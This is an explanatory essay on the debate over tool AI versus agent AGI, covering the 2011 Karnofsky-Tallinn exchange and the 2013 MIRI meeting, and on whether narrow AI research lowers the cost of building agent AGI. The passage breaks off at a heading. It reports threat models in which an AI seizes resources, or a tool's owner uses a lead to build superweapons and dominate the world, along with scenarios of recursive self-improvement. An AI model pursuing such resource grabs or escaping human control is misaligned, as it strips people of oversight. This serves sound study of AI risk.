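# Whether tool AI can compete with agent AGI, and whether narrow AI research makes agent AGI easier to build

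## What does the question ask, and where did it come from?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that returns information, predictions or plans and leaves people to act on them. Agent AI chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Either kind can be general or narrow, which means competent in one domain or a few. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as capable as skilled people across most intellectual work, and an agent AGI is one that also acts as an agent. Since 2011, people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have argued over whether tools could compete with agent AGI, meaning whether people with good enough tools could do what such an agent does, or even keep anyone from building one. A related question is whether research on narrow AI, much of it harmless in itself, makes agent AGI cheaper and easier to build.

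### Tools, agents and generality

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered a test for telling a tool from an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) described two programs that both start by using the available data to work out which action would score best on a chosen measure. The tool then reports that action to its user, along with its likely consequences and other options that scored well, while the agent performs it.

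Current usage of "agent" is looser. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition and compared those of two leading companies. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that independently accomplishes tasks on the user's behalf, while Anthropic defines it as a system in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of software. These definitions differ from Karnofsky's test even in ordinary cases. A program that spends an hour searching the web and then gives its user a memo fits Anthropic's definition because it directs its own search, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts fetching information from a website among an agent's actions. By Karnofsky's test the program is probably still a tool, because he allowed a tool some fixed and safe set of actions for gathering data, and the memo has no further effect until a person does something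 with it.

How much a system does by itself is separate from how many things it can do. A route planner is a narrow tool because it finds the way but leaves the driving to a person. A chess engine that plays its own games is a narrow agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classes chess programs as goal-directed because they rank winning above losing, though such programs can do nothing outside chess. The same engine is a tool when a player uses it only to analyse positions. A chatbot that only answers is a general tool, since it can explain an enzyme or draft a contract but cannot send the contract to anyone. The model behind the chatbot becomes a general agent when it is connected to a mouse and keyboard. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 pieces of software that AI agents can call, gives the mouse click as an example of a single function that allows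 a wide range of computer work.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rated four real systems on both properties, using scales from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools | 3 | 3 |

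The driverless car has the highest mark for autonomy but a lower mark for generality than either language model. These marks are judgements, and the systems are old by now, but the ordering is hard to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its scaffold, the ordinary software that surrounds a model and gives it memory, tools and the means to carry out its outputs. So "tool" and "agent" often describe how somebody has set a model up rather than the model itself.

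*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to grade progress towards AGI, also treats autonomy separately from performance and generality. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, its autonomy scale runs from "AI as a Tool", where a person controls the task and automates the dull parts, to "AI as an Agent", where the AI is fully autonomous. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible without forcing anyone to use them, and a large part of the dispute is over whether people will hold back.

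Definitions of "general" also differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a definition by Hendrycks and colleagues under which an AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Karnofsky's essay used the term for a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The early debate was about Karnofsky's kind of machine, so a forecast about an AGI that only meets the Hendrycks definition is about a different machine.

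### The exchange of 2011

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year before the essay, in an argument with Jaan Tallinn over the value of a small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute studied how to make a future AGI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be in keeping with what people want. Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, supported the institute and thought there was at least a 10% chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster. Karnofsky doubted that the institute's work would ever matter. Their discussion, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), began with a phone call on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until 24 June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call and suspected that the framework of friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out not to apply.

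On the phone Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions could not simply report them. Such a system was usually called an Oracle AI. Tallinn answered that the calculating might itself be dangerous, for example if the machine converted the planet into computing hardware to get its answer. Karnofsky thought this assumed too much. Two days later he wrote that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight by running procedures people already understood, only faster and more reliably. He argued that if researchers came to understand prediction equally well, a program could overtake people at predicting without rewriting its own code or gathering resources.

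His email of 15 May gave the idea its lasting illustration, Google Maps. The user states a goal and gets back a set of instructions, with a view of what following them would lead to. If the user dislikes the route, they add a constraint and ask again. The software does not drive the car unless somebody goes to the trouble of connecting it to one. Karnofsky's proposal was an AGI on this pattern, which the two men came to call GMAGI, and on 18 May he wrote it out as a short program. Simplified, it runs:

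```
goal = understand(what the user asked for)
for each action in the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = rate(outcome, goal)
    if score is the best so far, remember this action
report(the best action)
```

The `understand` function turns a request into a scoring rule, and Karnofsky wanted it to grasp what a speaker means about as well as a person does. `predict` takes one action and a fixed body of data, larger than any human could process, and estimates what would follow. He imagined it predicting the way humans do, but on much better hardware. `rate` applies the scoring rule to the predicted outcome. `report` breaks the highest-scoring action into its parts and shows the forecasts for different times and under different assumptions. Nothing in the listing executes the action. Karnofsky argued that only `predict` had to do anything that existing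 people and computers could not, and he asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him.

Tallinn named `predict`, and later called it a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. That seems fair, since the program's one difficult line calls a function that nobody knew how to write. The list of possible actions can also be far too long to score one at a time. Ten choices at each of twenty steps give 10^20 possible plans, so a working version would need a clever way to find the plans worth scoring. Tallinn also objected that a trivial extra loop would turn the reporting program into an acting one, and Karnofsky conceded that this was probably true.

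The subject of narrow AI came up because of a remark by Karnofsky about self-improvement. He thought GMAGI could easily be clever enough to design all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, yet be unable to improve its own method of prediction. Tallinn took this to mean that the system was not general at all. In his email of 13 June he described it as "effectively" a narrow AI that augments people in strategically important fields. As he understood it, the system could not program, and it could not predict what individual people would do in fields where they surpassed it. He then asked how powerful human teams with narrow AI could become, and whether they could become powerful enough "to delay or block the arrival of 'true' AGI", perhaps by making possible a world government that controlled everything. He said that these questions deserved study and that the Singularity Institute was qualified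 to study them.

Tallinn saw reasons both for and against expecting such teams to be powerful. Narrow systems would grow much stronger as algorithms and hardware improved, but attackers could exploit whatever the systems were bad at to harm them and their owners. He also doubted that a machine too limited to write programs could forecast a world full of intelligent agents, since forecasting seemed to him at least as hard as programming. He put the probability that narrow AI would prevent AGI at "nontrivial but significantly below 50%".

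That number is one well-informed person's considered guess. It isn't based on a calculation, has no date attached, and covers only narrow AI.

Karnofsky replied on 15 June that GMAGI need not be narrow. He argued that evolution had shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and that a machine that copied the result might be unable to improve on it without similar trials, however intelligent it was. Even if it could improve itself, its owner might prefer not to let it. An owner who had just switched it on would be confident of at least a week's lead over everybody else, and could spend that week developing superweapons or other inventions that made the lead permanent. Karnofsky found it hard to imagine a fully general, autonomous, self-improving AI arriving before some team with tools had made the Singularity Institute's work irrelevant. This claim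 is weaker than saying that tools would prevent agent AGI. A team could make the Institute's work irrelevant by conquering the world and stopping all other AI projects, but also by studying AGI safety much faster than the Institute did, and in that case agent AGI might well follow.

On 21 June Tallinn agreed to define GMAGI as a full AGI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. He did not accept the conclusion. Evolution had worked under heavy constraints and had selected for the survival of genes, so he expected a machine to find easy improvements that evolution had missed. He also expected AGI developers to use their half-finished system as a programmer, because software teams are always short of good programmers.

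At the end of the exchange, on 24 June, Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as near certainty, 99% or more, that the first AGI would be a GMAGI, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another type. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his view but close enough for their purposes. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10%, and probably less than 1% once he weighed further evidence. His estimate of 13 June was about a different question, whether narrow AI would stop AGI from arriving, so the two numbers don't show that he changed his mind. He never gave a probability that a general tool would prevent agent AGI, which is the case Karnofsky had in mind when he wrote of superweapons and a week's lead.

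### The essay of 2012

The 2011 emails mention oracles and Google Maps, but the paired terms "tool" and "agent" reached a wide audience through Karnofsky's essay, posted in May 2012 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in AI risk. He complained that the Singularity Institute assumed an AGI would be an agent, and that its discussions of Oracle AI pictured an agent shut in a box. His tool was supposed to have no overarching aim that needed confining. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both published replies. A reader started a thread on this objection, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, and a much later post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, credits the essay with introducing the distinction. That seems right for the terms, but the idea was already in the 2011 emails.

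Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would choose agents to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He replied in the essay that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of Friendliness anyway, and that the proper remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also thought that specialised AI might change the world beyond recognition before any AGI appeared. He did not say how far society's ability to restrain the builders of agents would depend on these narrow tools.

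### Two meanings of "compete"

Tools could compete with agent AGI through equal performance, where people using tools do the same work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses a similar worry, that useful systems may have to run experiments, ask questions and adapt as they go, and that a system that only predicts would then lose out to those that act. Tools could also compete through prevention, where they help someone stop everyone else from building agent AGI, as in Tallinn's question about delaying or blocking it.

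Tool AI could succeed in one sense without succeeding in the other. Tools might match agents at nearly all paid work without preventing agent AGI, because a laboratory that wants an agent can still build one. Tools might also be far slower than an agent AGI would be and still prevent it, if they gave a government decisive control before any agent AGI existed. Partial success counts for much more in performance than in prevention. A tool that keeps half the market is competing fairly well, but one agent project that slips through may be enough for prevention to fail.

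The barrier to building agent AGI, meaning the money, computing power, knowledge and skilled people required, therefore matters much more for prevention than for equal performance. When the barrier falls, tools usually become cheaper to build too, so the effect on equal performance is unclear. But the barrier determines how long a preventer has before anyone can afford to build an agent AGI, and how many actors the preventer must watch after that. As an invented example, suppose an agent AGI would cost $100 billion today and the cost halves every year. A few states and very large companies could pay that now. The cost would fall to about $3 billion after five years and about $100 million after ten, which thousands of organisations could afford. If the cost halved only every two years, it would still be about $3 billion after ten years, and a preventer would have far fewer projects to find.

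Karnofsky could set these questions aside in 2011 because he pictured a tool AGI that arrived suddenly and gave its owner an insurmountable lead within days. If tools improve gradually instead, there are years in which agent AGI could become easier to build, and research on the tools may be part of the reason.

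## Does research on narrow AI make agent AGI easier to build?

The strongest version of the claim is that narrow AI research makes agent AGI easier to build even when nobody is trying to build one. Companies fund research into better photo search, translation or game graphics because it earns them money. They publish much of what they find, and the chips, software and trained people remain available. Anyone who later tries to build an agent AGI can use all of this and only has to develop what is missing. If that is right, a ban on AGI projects would delay agent AGI less than it appears to, because building one would keep getting easier while everyone obeyed the ban.

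History supports much of the argument that narrow AI research makes agent AGI easier to build. But it is a weaker guide to the present, because general systems have already incorporated most of what they needed from narrow fields, and companies now spend heavily on general systems directly.

### How results travel

Narrow AI research most directly makes agent AGI easier to build by producing algorithms that other developers can reuse at almost no cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. If a technique from image recognition lets a language model reach the same level with half the computing power, it doubles efficiency and halves a large part of the barrier to building agent AGI.

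Chips and software also carry over easily. A chip that multiplies large arrays of numbers quickly is as useful for a language model as for a face recogniser, and so is a free library of training code. Data carry over less evenly. A million labelled photographs won't teach a program to write contracts, but a test that marks answers automatically can become training material for any system able to attempt it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes one such test, SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report and checks the repair with the project's own tests. General models can take SWE-bench even though it measures a single skill.

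Researchers take their skills with them when they change subject. Dario Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu before co-founding Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever worked on image recognition and translation before co-founding OpenAI.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make the AI better still. They think this is plainly happening already inside individual companies. They also point out that AI laboratories get most of their budgets from outside investors rather than from sales, so a product's effect on investors' expectations may matter more than its revenue. But the products driving this loop today are chatbots and coding agents, which aren't narrow. Narrow products did more for investment earlier, when people who bought graphics cards to play games paid for the hardware that AI researchers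 would later use.

In the 2011 phone call, Amodei suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might come up with insights within a few years that would change everyone's view of intelligent systems. Karnofsky and Tallinn record that Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead. The history of three techniques shows that Amodei's guess has held up better.

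### Graphics processors and image recognition

Chip companies developed graphics processors to draw video games, which requires doing the same small calculation for many points on a screen at once. Training a neural network requires similar work. The network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes these slightly until the outputs match a set of examples. From 2007, Nvidia's CUDA software let programmers use the company's graphics processors for calculations unrelated to graphics.

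Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton applied this in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Their network, now known as AlexNet, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples. Its 60 million parameters were too many for the memory of one gaming card, so they split it across two and trained it for five or six days. Their entry in that year's ImageNet contest averaged several such networks. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

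AlexNet gave other fields a working method by showing that a large network, plenty of examples and cheap graphics processors could beat years of hand-designed image features. The paper predicted further gains simply from faster processors and bigger datasets. Researchers elsewhere also took up its training tricks, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't just memorise the examples. Convolution, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture, proved much less useful for language. AlexNet could only label pictures, so researchers still had to work out how to make networks learn from unlabelled text, keep track of long passages and choose actions.

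AlexNet is a narrow tool, but the research behind it is harder to call narrow. Hinton had spent decades studying how networks of simple units can learn, and images were a good way to show that they could. The processors AlexNet ran on came from the games industry, so they would still have been available if narrow AI research had stopped before 2012.

### Attention, from translation to language models

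In 2014 a neural translation program typically had two parts. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into one fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. Translation quality dropped for long sentences, because the list stayed the same length no matter how many words it had to represent.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), kept a separate list of numbers *h* for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder scores all the source words for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then works from the weighted average

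*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ

where *α*ᵢⱼ is the weight that output word *i* gives to source word *j*. If the decoder is about to translate "bank", it might put 0.8 of the weight on "bank", 0.15 on "river" and the rest elsewhere. This is attention. On English-to-French translation it raised the program's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

Vaswani and colleagues were still working mainly on translation when they introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier networks read a sentence word by word, and each step depended on the one before. The transformer lets every word attend to the other words directly, so in training it can process a whole sentence at once. Graphics processors are very well suited to this, and the team trained its largest model on eight of them in three and a half days. The transformer also uses several parts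 taken from image recognition, including dropout and residual connections. Residual connections are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer so that very deep networks can still learn. He and colleagues introduced them in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

The step from translation to general language models changed the task more than the architecture. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then gave it a little extra training for each of twelve tests. It beat the best earlier results on nine. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues scaled this approach up to a model with 175 billion parameters and found that it could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

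The central mechanism passed from a translation tool to general models almost intact, which is the best case for the strong claim. But the translation work did not provide the discovery that next-word prediction at a very large scale yields broad competence, or the money to try it. People reading the translation research on long French sentences in 2014 had little reason to think that AGI had just become easier to build.

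### Reinforcement learning, from games to agents

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Mnih and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined this with a neural network that took only the screen's pixels as input. The same design learned seven video games, beating earlier methods at six and a human expert at three.

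Karnofsky considered this route in 2011. He accepted that a program could in theory teach itself superhuman chess, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, but he observed that people had written nearly all useful superhuman programs themselves. That observation was soon out of date. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero had learned chess from the rules alone and then beaten Stockfish, a leading chess program. Karnofsky's doubt about general intelligence was sounder. He thought that learning it by trial and error would require a perfect simulation of the whole world, which games did not provide.

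Researchers needed a reward for tasks that have no score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict the answers. They used that network's predictions as the reward, and the robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The same year, Schulman and colleagues published *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which introduced a training rule that limits how far each update can change the program's behaviour. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

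Ouyang and colleagues applied both methods to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People ranked the model's answers, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. The researchers then used Schulman's rule to train the model to give answers that the second network predicted people would rank highly. Human judges preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned model with 175 billion.

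Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, came from a further change of reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one recipe. It used a relative of Schulman's rule and rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers, and accuracy on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Although the training rule transferred, DeepSeek reported failure with the kind of tree search that had made game programs so strong. A chess position allows a few dozen moves, while the possible continuations of a text multiply far faster, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge half-finished answers well enough. The method also depended on a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which no game could have provided.

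The same training can produce agents if the reward depends on finishing a job, such as repairing software so that it passes its tests. This history differs from the other two because most of the early systems were narrow agents. A ban on narrow agents that still allowed narrow tools would have stopped the Atari and chess work but not AlexNet or machine translation.

### Work that left little behind

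Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a smaller step towards AGI than it seemed. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu explain in *Deep Blue* (2002) that they built custom chips to judge positions by about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. Neither the features nor the chips could be used for anything but chess.

Expert systems have a similar history. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections with several hundred if-then rules that its developers drew from interviews with doctors. The developers later removed the medical rules and offered the remaining engine, EMYCIN, for other subjects, and one group used it for lung disease. But people had to write the rules for each new subject from scratch, and that took the most work.

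Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building researchers' own knowledge of a subject into programs helps for a while, but that general methods that exploit growing computing power, namely search and learning, eventually overtake those programs. Attention and AlexNet's training recipe are among these general methods, while MYCIN's rules and Deep Blue's list of features are not. Deep Blue also relied on a huge search, which Sutton credits for its victory, so a single narrow project can combine methods that are useful for other problems with work that is specific to its own.

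Sutton's essay weakens the strong claim, since it implies that a lot of work on narrow AI contributes nothing to AGI. Narrow research lowers the barrier to AGI when its methods don't depend on the domain. Whether they do is often clear only in hindsight, which makes this research harder to regulate.

There is also an argument that narrow projects delay AGI. While an engineer spends five years on a crop-disease detector, neither she nor the chips she uses are available for work on general agents. Tallinn made a related point in 2011, when Karnofsky said the Singularity Institute should be able to produce marketable inventions along the way. Tallinn compared that to asking that the cure for a terminal disease also be good for something else, though he allowed that selling products was an obvious tactic for a commercial AGI start-up.

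Narrow AI projects must divert people and chips from AGI projects whenever the supply of both is fixed, and over a few months it nearly is. Over several years, the supply responds to demand. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This growth suggests that scarcity hasn't held AGI projects back very much, but it doesn't prove that diversion is negligible, because nobody knows how fast AGI projects would have grown without competition from narrow ones. A boom in narrow AI can also enlarge the pool of people from which AGI developers later hire.

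### The "massive kluge"

In October 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to argue about the institute's strategy. The institute published the edited transcript under its new name, as MIRI (2014). Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms or something like that". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that works. His point was that such a system would look very different from one designed to be safe from the start.

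If AGI were a kluge, every finished narrow system would be a possible component, and each one would make AGI slightly easier to build. Amodei raised a similar idea at the meeting, asking whether Yudkowsky imagined putting 80 modules together like Lego. He suggested that within 10 or 20 years Google might sell a vision module good enough to fly a plane or guide a robot, and asked whether it would be safe to put that module into a larger AI. Yudkowsky first asked whether the module worked like the human brain. He said that most of the cortex may run roughly the same algorithm, in which case a vision system built the same way would be much more likely to generalise to other things.

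Yudkowsky had asked the right question, although the general algorithm owed little to neuroscience. A transformer is one network that learns many skills through a single training process, rather than separate systems for translation, chess and image classification wired together. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) brought the same design back to vision, showing that a nearly standard transformer could classify pictures split into a sequence of small patches.

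So Muehlhauser was right about machine learning but mostly wrong about assembling agent AGI from narrow parts. The scaffold is still partly a kluge, since a model may call a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code, but these tools are largely ordinary software that predates the models. A finished narrow product, such as a superb protein-folding program, therefore does little to lower the barrier to agent AGI, though the methods and data behind it might lower it.

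### Which way does the help flow now?

Karnofsky's demand that AGI insights should yield better speech recognition and translation along the way was reasonable, and general models have since met it. Many specialised products now begin as a general model. Sellergren and colleagues' *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google's MedGemma was made by further training Gemma 3, a general model with published parameters, on medical images and text. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes robot controllers that Google DeepMind built on its general model Gemini 2.0. Anthropic says that its general model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a 2026 programme called Project Glasswing. Specialised scanners and people used to do this work.

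Narrow work still helps general models too, sometimes indirectly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) used Gemini models to propose changes to computer programs, scored the results with automatic tests and fed the best ones into the next round. The system found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The optimising task was narrow, but the system relied on a general model to propose good changes.

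A few examples can't show which of the two flows is larger, but they make it likely that stopping narrow research today would slow agent AGI much less than stopping it in 2012 would have. They also weaken the diversion argument, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool built on a general model may be adding to the demand for general models.

### AI as a research aid

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together. Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, disagreed. According to MIRI's summary, he expected that AIs below human level would not greatly change how people developed later ones. He noted that programmers already had tools to help them. Amodei mentioned compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, and Steinhardt mentioned Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. These tools are narrow,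 and although they were useful, they had not set off runaway progress in AI.

Tallinn argued in 2011 that developers would use a half-finished AGI to work on itself. He, too, used compilers as an example, since developers use them to compile compilers. Karnofsky agreed that developers would do this, but he saw it as people working with tools, very different from a machine rewriting its own code until it surpasses its developers. In a passage from his 2012 essay, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he added that self-improving algorithms hadn't led to many "explosions" in software so far, and that the idea could apply to narrow AI as well as AGI.

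Eric Drexler took a middle position in *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that AI research consists of tasks that developers can automate one by one. AI could therefore speed up its own development through many separate services, some narrow and some broad, with no single agent that improves itself.

If Anthropic's figures of June 2026 are anywhere near right, Steinhardt's prediction was mostly wrong. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced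 about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure is somewhat lower.

Anthropic's tests on set tasks are more informative than counts of code. The company regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI and asks them to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved a roughly threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people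 chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Since Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had gone badly, the result is better evidence that the models have improved than that they have better judgement than people. Anthropic also argues against treating judgement as decisive, because brilliant ideas are rare in AI and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

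All of this comes from a company with an interest in the answer, and staff are poor judges of their own speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't assess the Mythos poll. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, which Steinhardt had discounted.

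None of these figures shows that *narrow* AI speeds up the building of AGI. Claude can write essays and discuss law in addition to optimising code, and Anthropic uses it as an agent to do the job that Tallinn expected of a half-finished AGI. AlphaEvolve is a general model applied to a narrow class of problems. Compilers, proof checkers, MYCIN's rule engine, AlexNet and Deep Blue are narrow.

How much the help matters for the barrier depends partly on whether it feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and ask what happens after a gain of one point. The better AI raises research effort by some percentage. On their estimates, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that extra effort raises efficiency in the same proportion. Efficiency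 then feeds back into capability, and they estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. If the loop returns more than the one point it began with, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power. The condition is

1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1

where *e* is the gain in research effort per point. It has to exceed about 0.15, or 15%.

They then compare this with Anthropic's poll. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Even a full fourfold gain since then would be only about 9% per point, so each point would lead to a little less than 0.6 of a further point, and the effect would shrink with each round. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's own survey of technical workers, would be about 4% per point.

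The margin would disappear if algorithmic progress were much faster than a tripling each year. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold gain a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the fourfold gain would then exceed it. But the poll probably overstates the gain, and labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return per point to rise as models improve, and they rightly call their calculation very rough.

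Steinhardt could be wrong even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining, because a one-off doubling of research speed would already have a large effect on the barrier. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining loops from others with a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. Small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid below 1 if other things drive it, and a system can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

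A truly narrow research aid would run into limits sooner than Claude does. Cunningham and colleagues explain why with an example in which training a system requires two processes and AI can improve only one. Suppose each process costs $50 million. If AI makes the one it can improve ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million, but further improvements can't bring it below $50 million. They call the result a growth spurt. Some tasks also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

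Even general models may help unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than on everything. By "narrow capabilities" they mean skills of general models, so this differs from progress in narrow systems. The acceleration could still spread if, for example, a model trying to raise a benchmark score found a way to learn from far fewer examples. Experiments also require computing power as well as ideas. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, so a laboratory with capable AI but few chips might gain much less than Anthropic has.

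## How fast does the barrier fall?

The first laboratory to reach a new level of capability pays for its failed experiments as well as for the training run that works. A laboratory that reaches the same level two years later knows that it can be done, often knows roughly how, and buys better chips. The two costs have been moving in opposite directions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Even if each dollar bought 40% more computing power every year, the cost of training such a model would have nearly tripled annually. Meanwhile, the computing power needed to match a given older model has fallen, by most estimates several-fold a year.

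Researchers can roughly measure how fast the computing needed to match an existing AI system is falling. If matching GPT-5 takes a sixth as much computing each year as the year before, a government can estimate when a university could afford to train an equivalent. But this trend can't be used to predict when the first agent AGI might be built, because it starts from a system that already exists. An agent AGI might take ten times GPT-5's computing or ten thousand times, or it might need an idea that nobody has had yet. The trend is useful for estimating how long the first builder would remain nearly alone.

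### A simple model of the wait

Suppose somebody has just demonstrated a capability, and a smaller actor wants to build a system that has it too. Let *K* be the cost of doing so today and *B* the smaller actor's budget. Each year, better algorithms and data divide the computing needed by a factor *a*, and better hardware divides the price of computing by a factor *h*. After *t* years the cost is *K* / (*a* × *h*)^*t*. It equals the budget when

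*t* = ln(*K*/*B*) / ln(*a* × *h*)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For illustration, let *K* be an invented $1 billion, *B* an invented $10 million and *h* 1.4, which is close to a doubling of computing per dollar every two years. The wait is about 3.2 years if *a* is 3, 2.2 years if *a* is 6 and 1.5 years if *a* is 16. The earlier invented example was cautious by comparison. It had the cost of an agent AGI halving every year, so a thousandfold fall took ten years. With *a* at 3 and *h* at 1.4, the same fall would take less than five.

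The formula covers only computing. The barrier also includes skilled people, whose pay doesn't tend to fall by two-thirds a year. But growing budgets shorten the wait. At *a* = 3, an actor whose budget doubles every year waits 2.2 years instead of 3.2, the same as if the budget were fixed and *a* were 6.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

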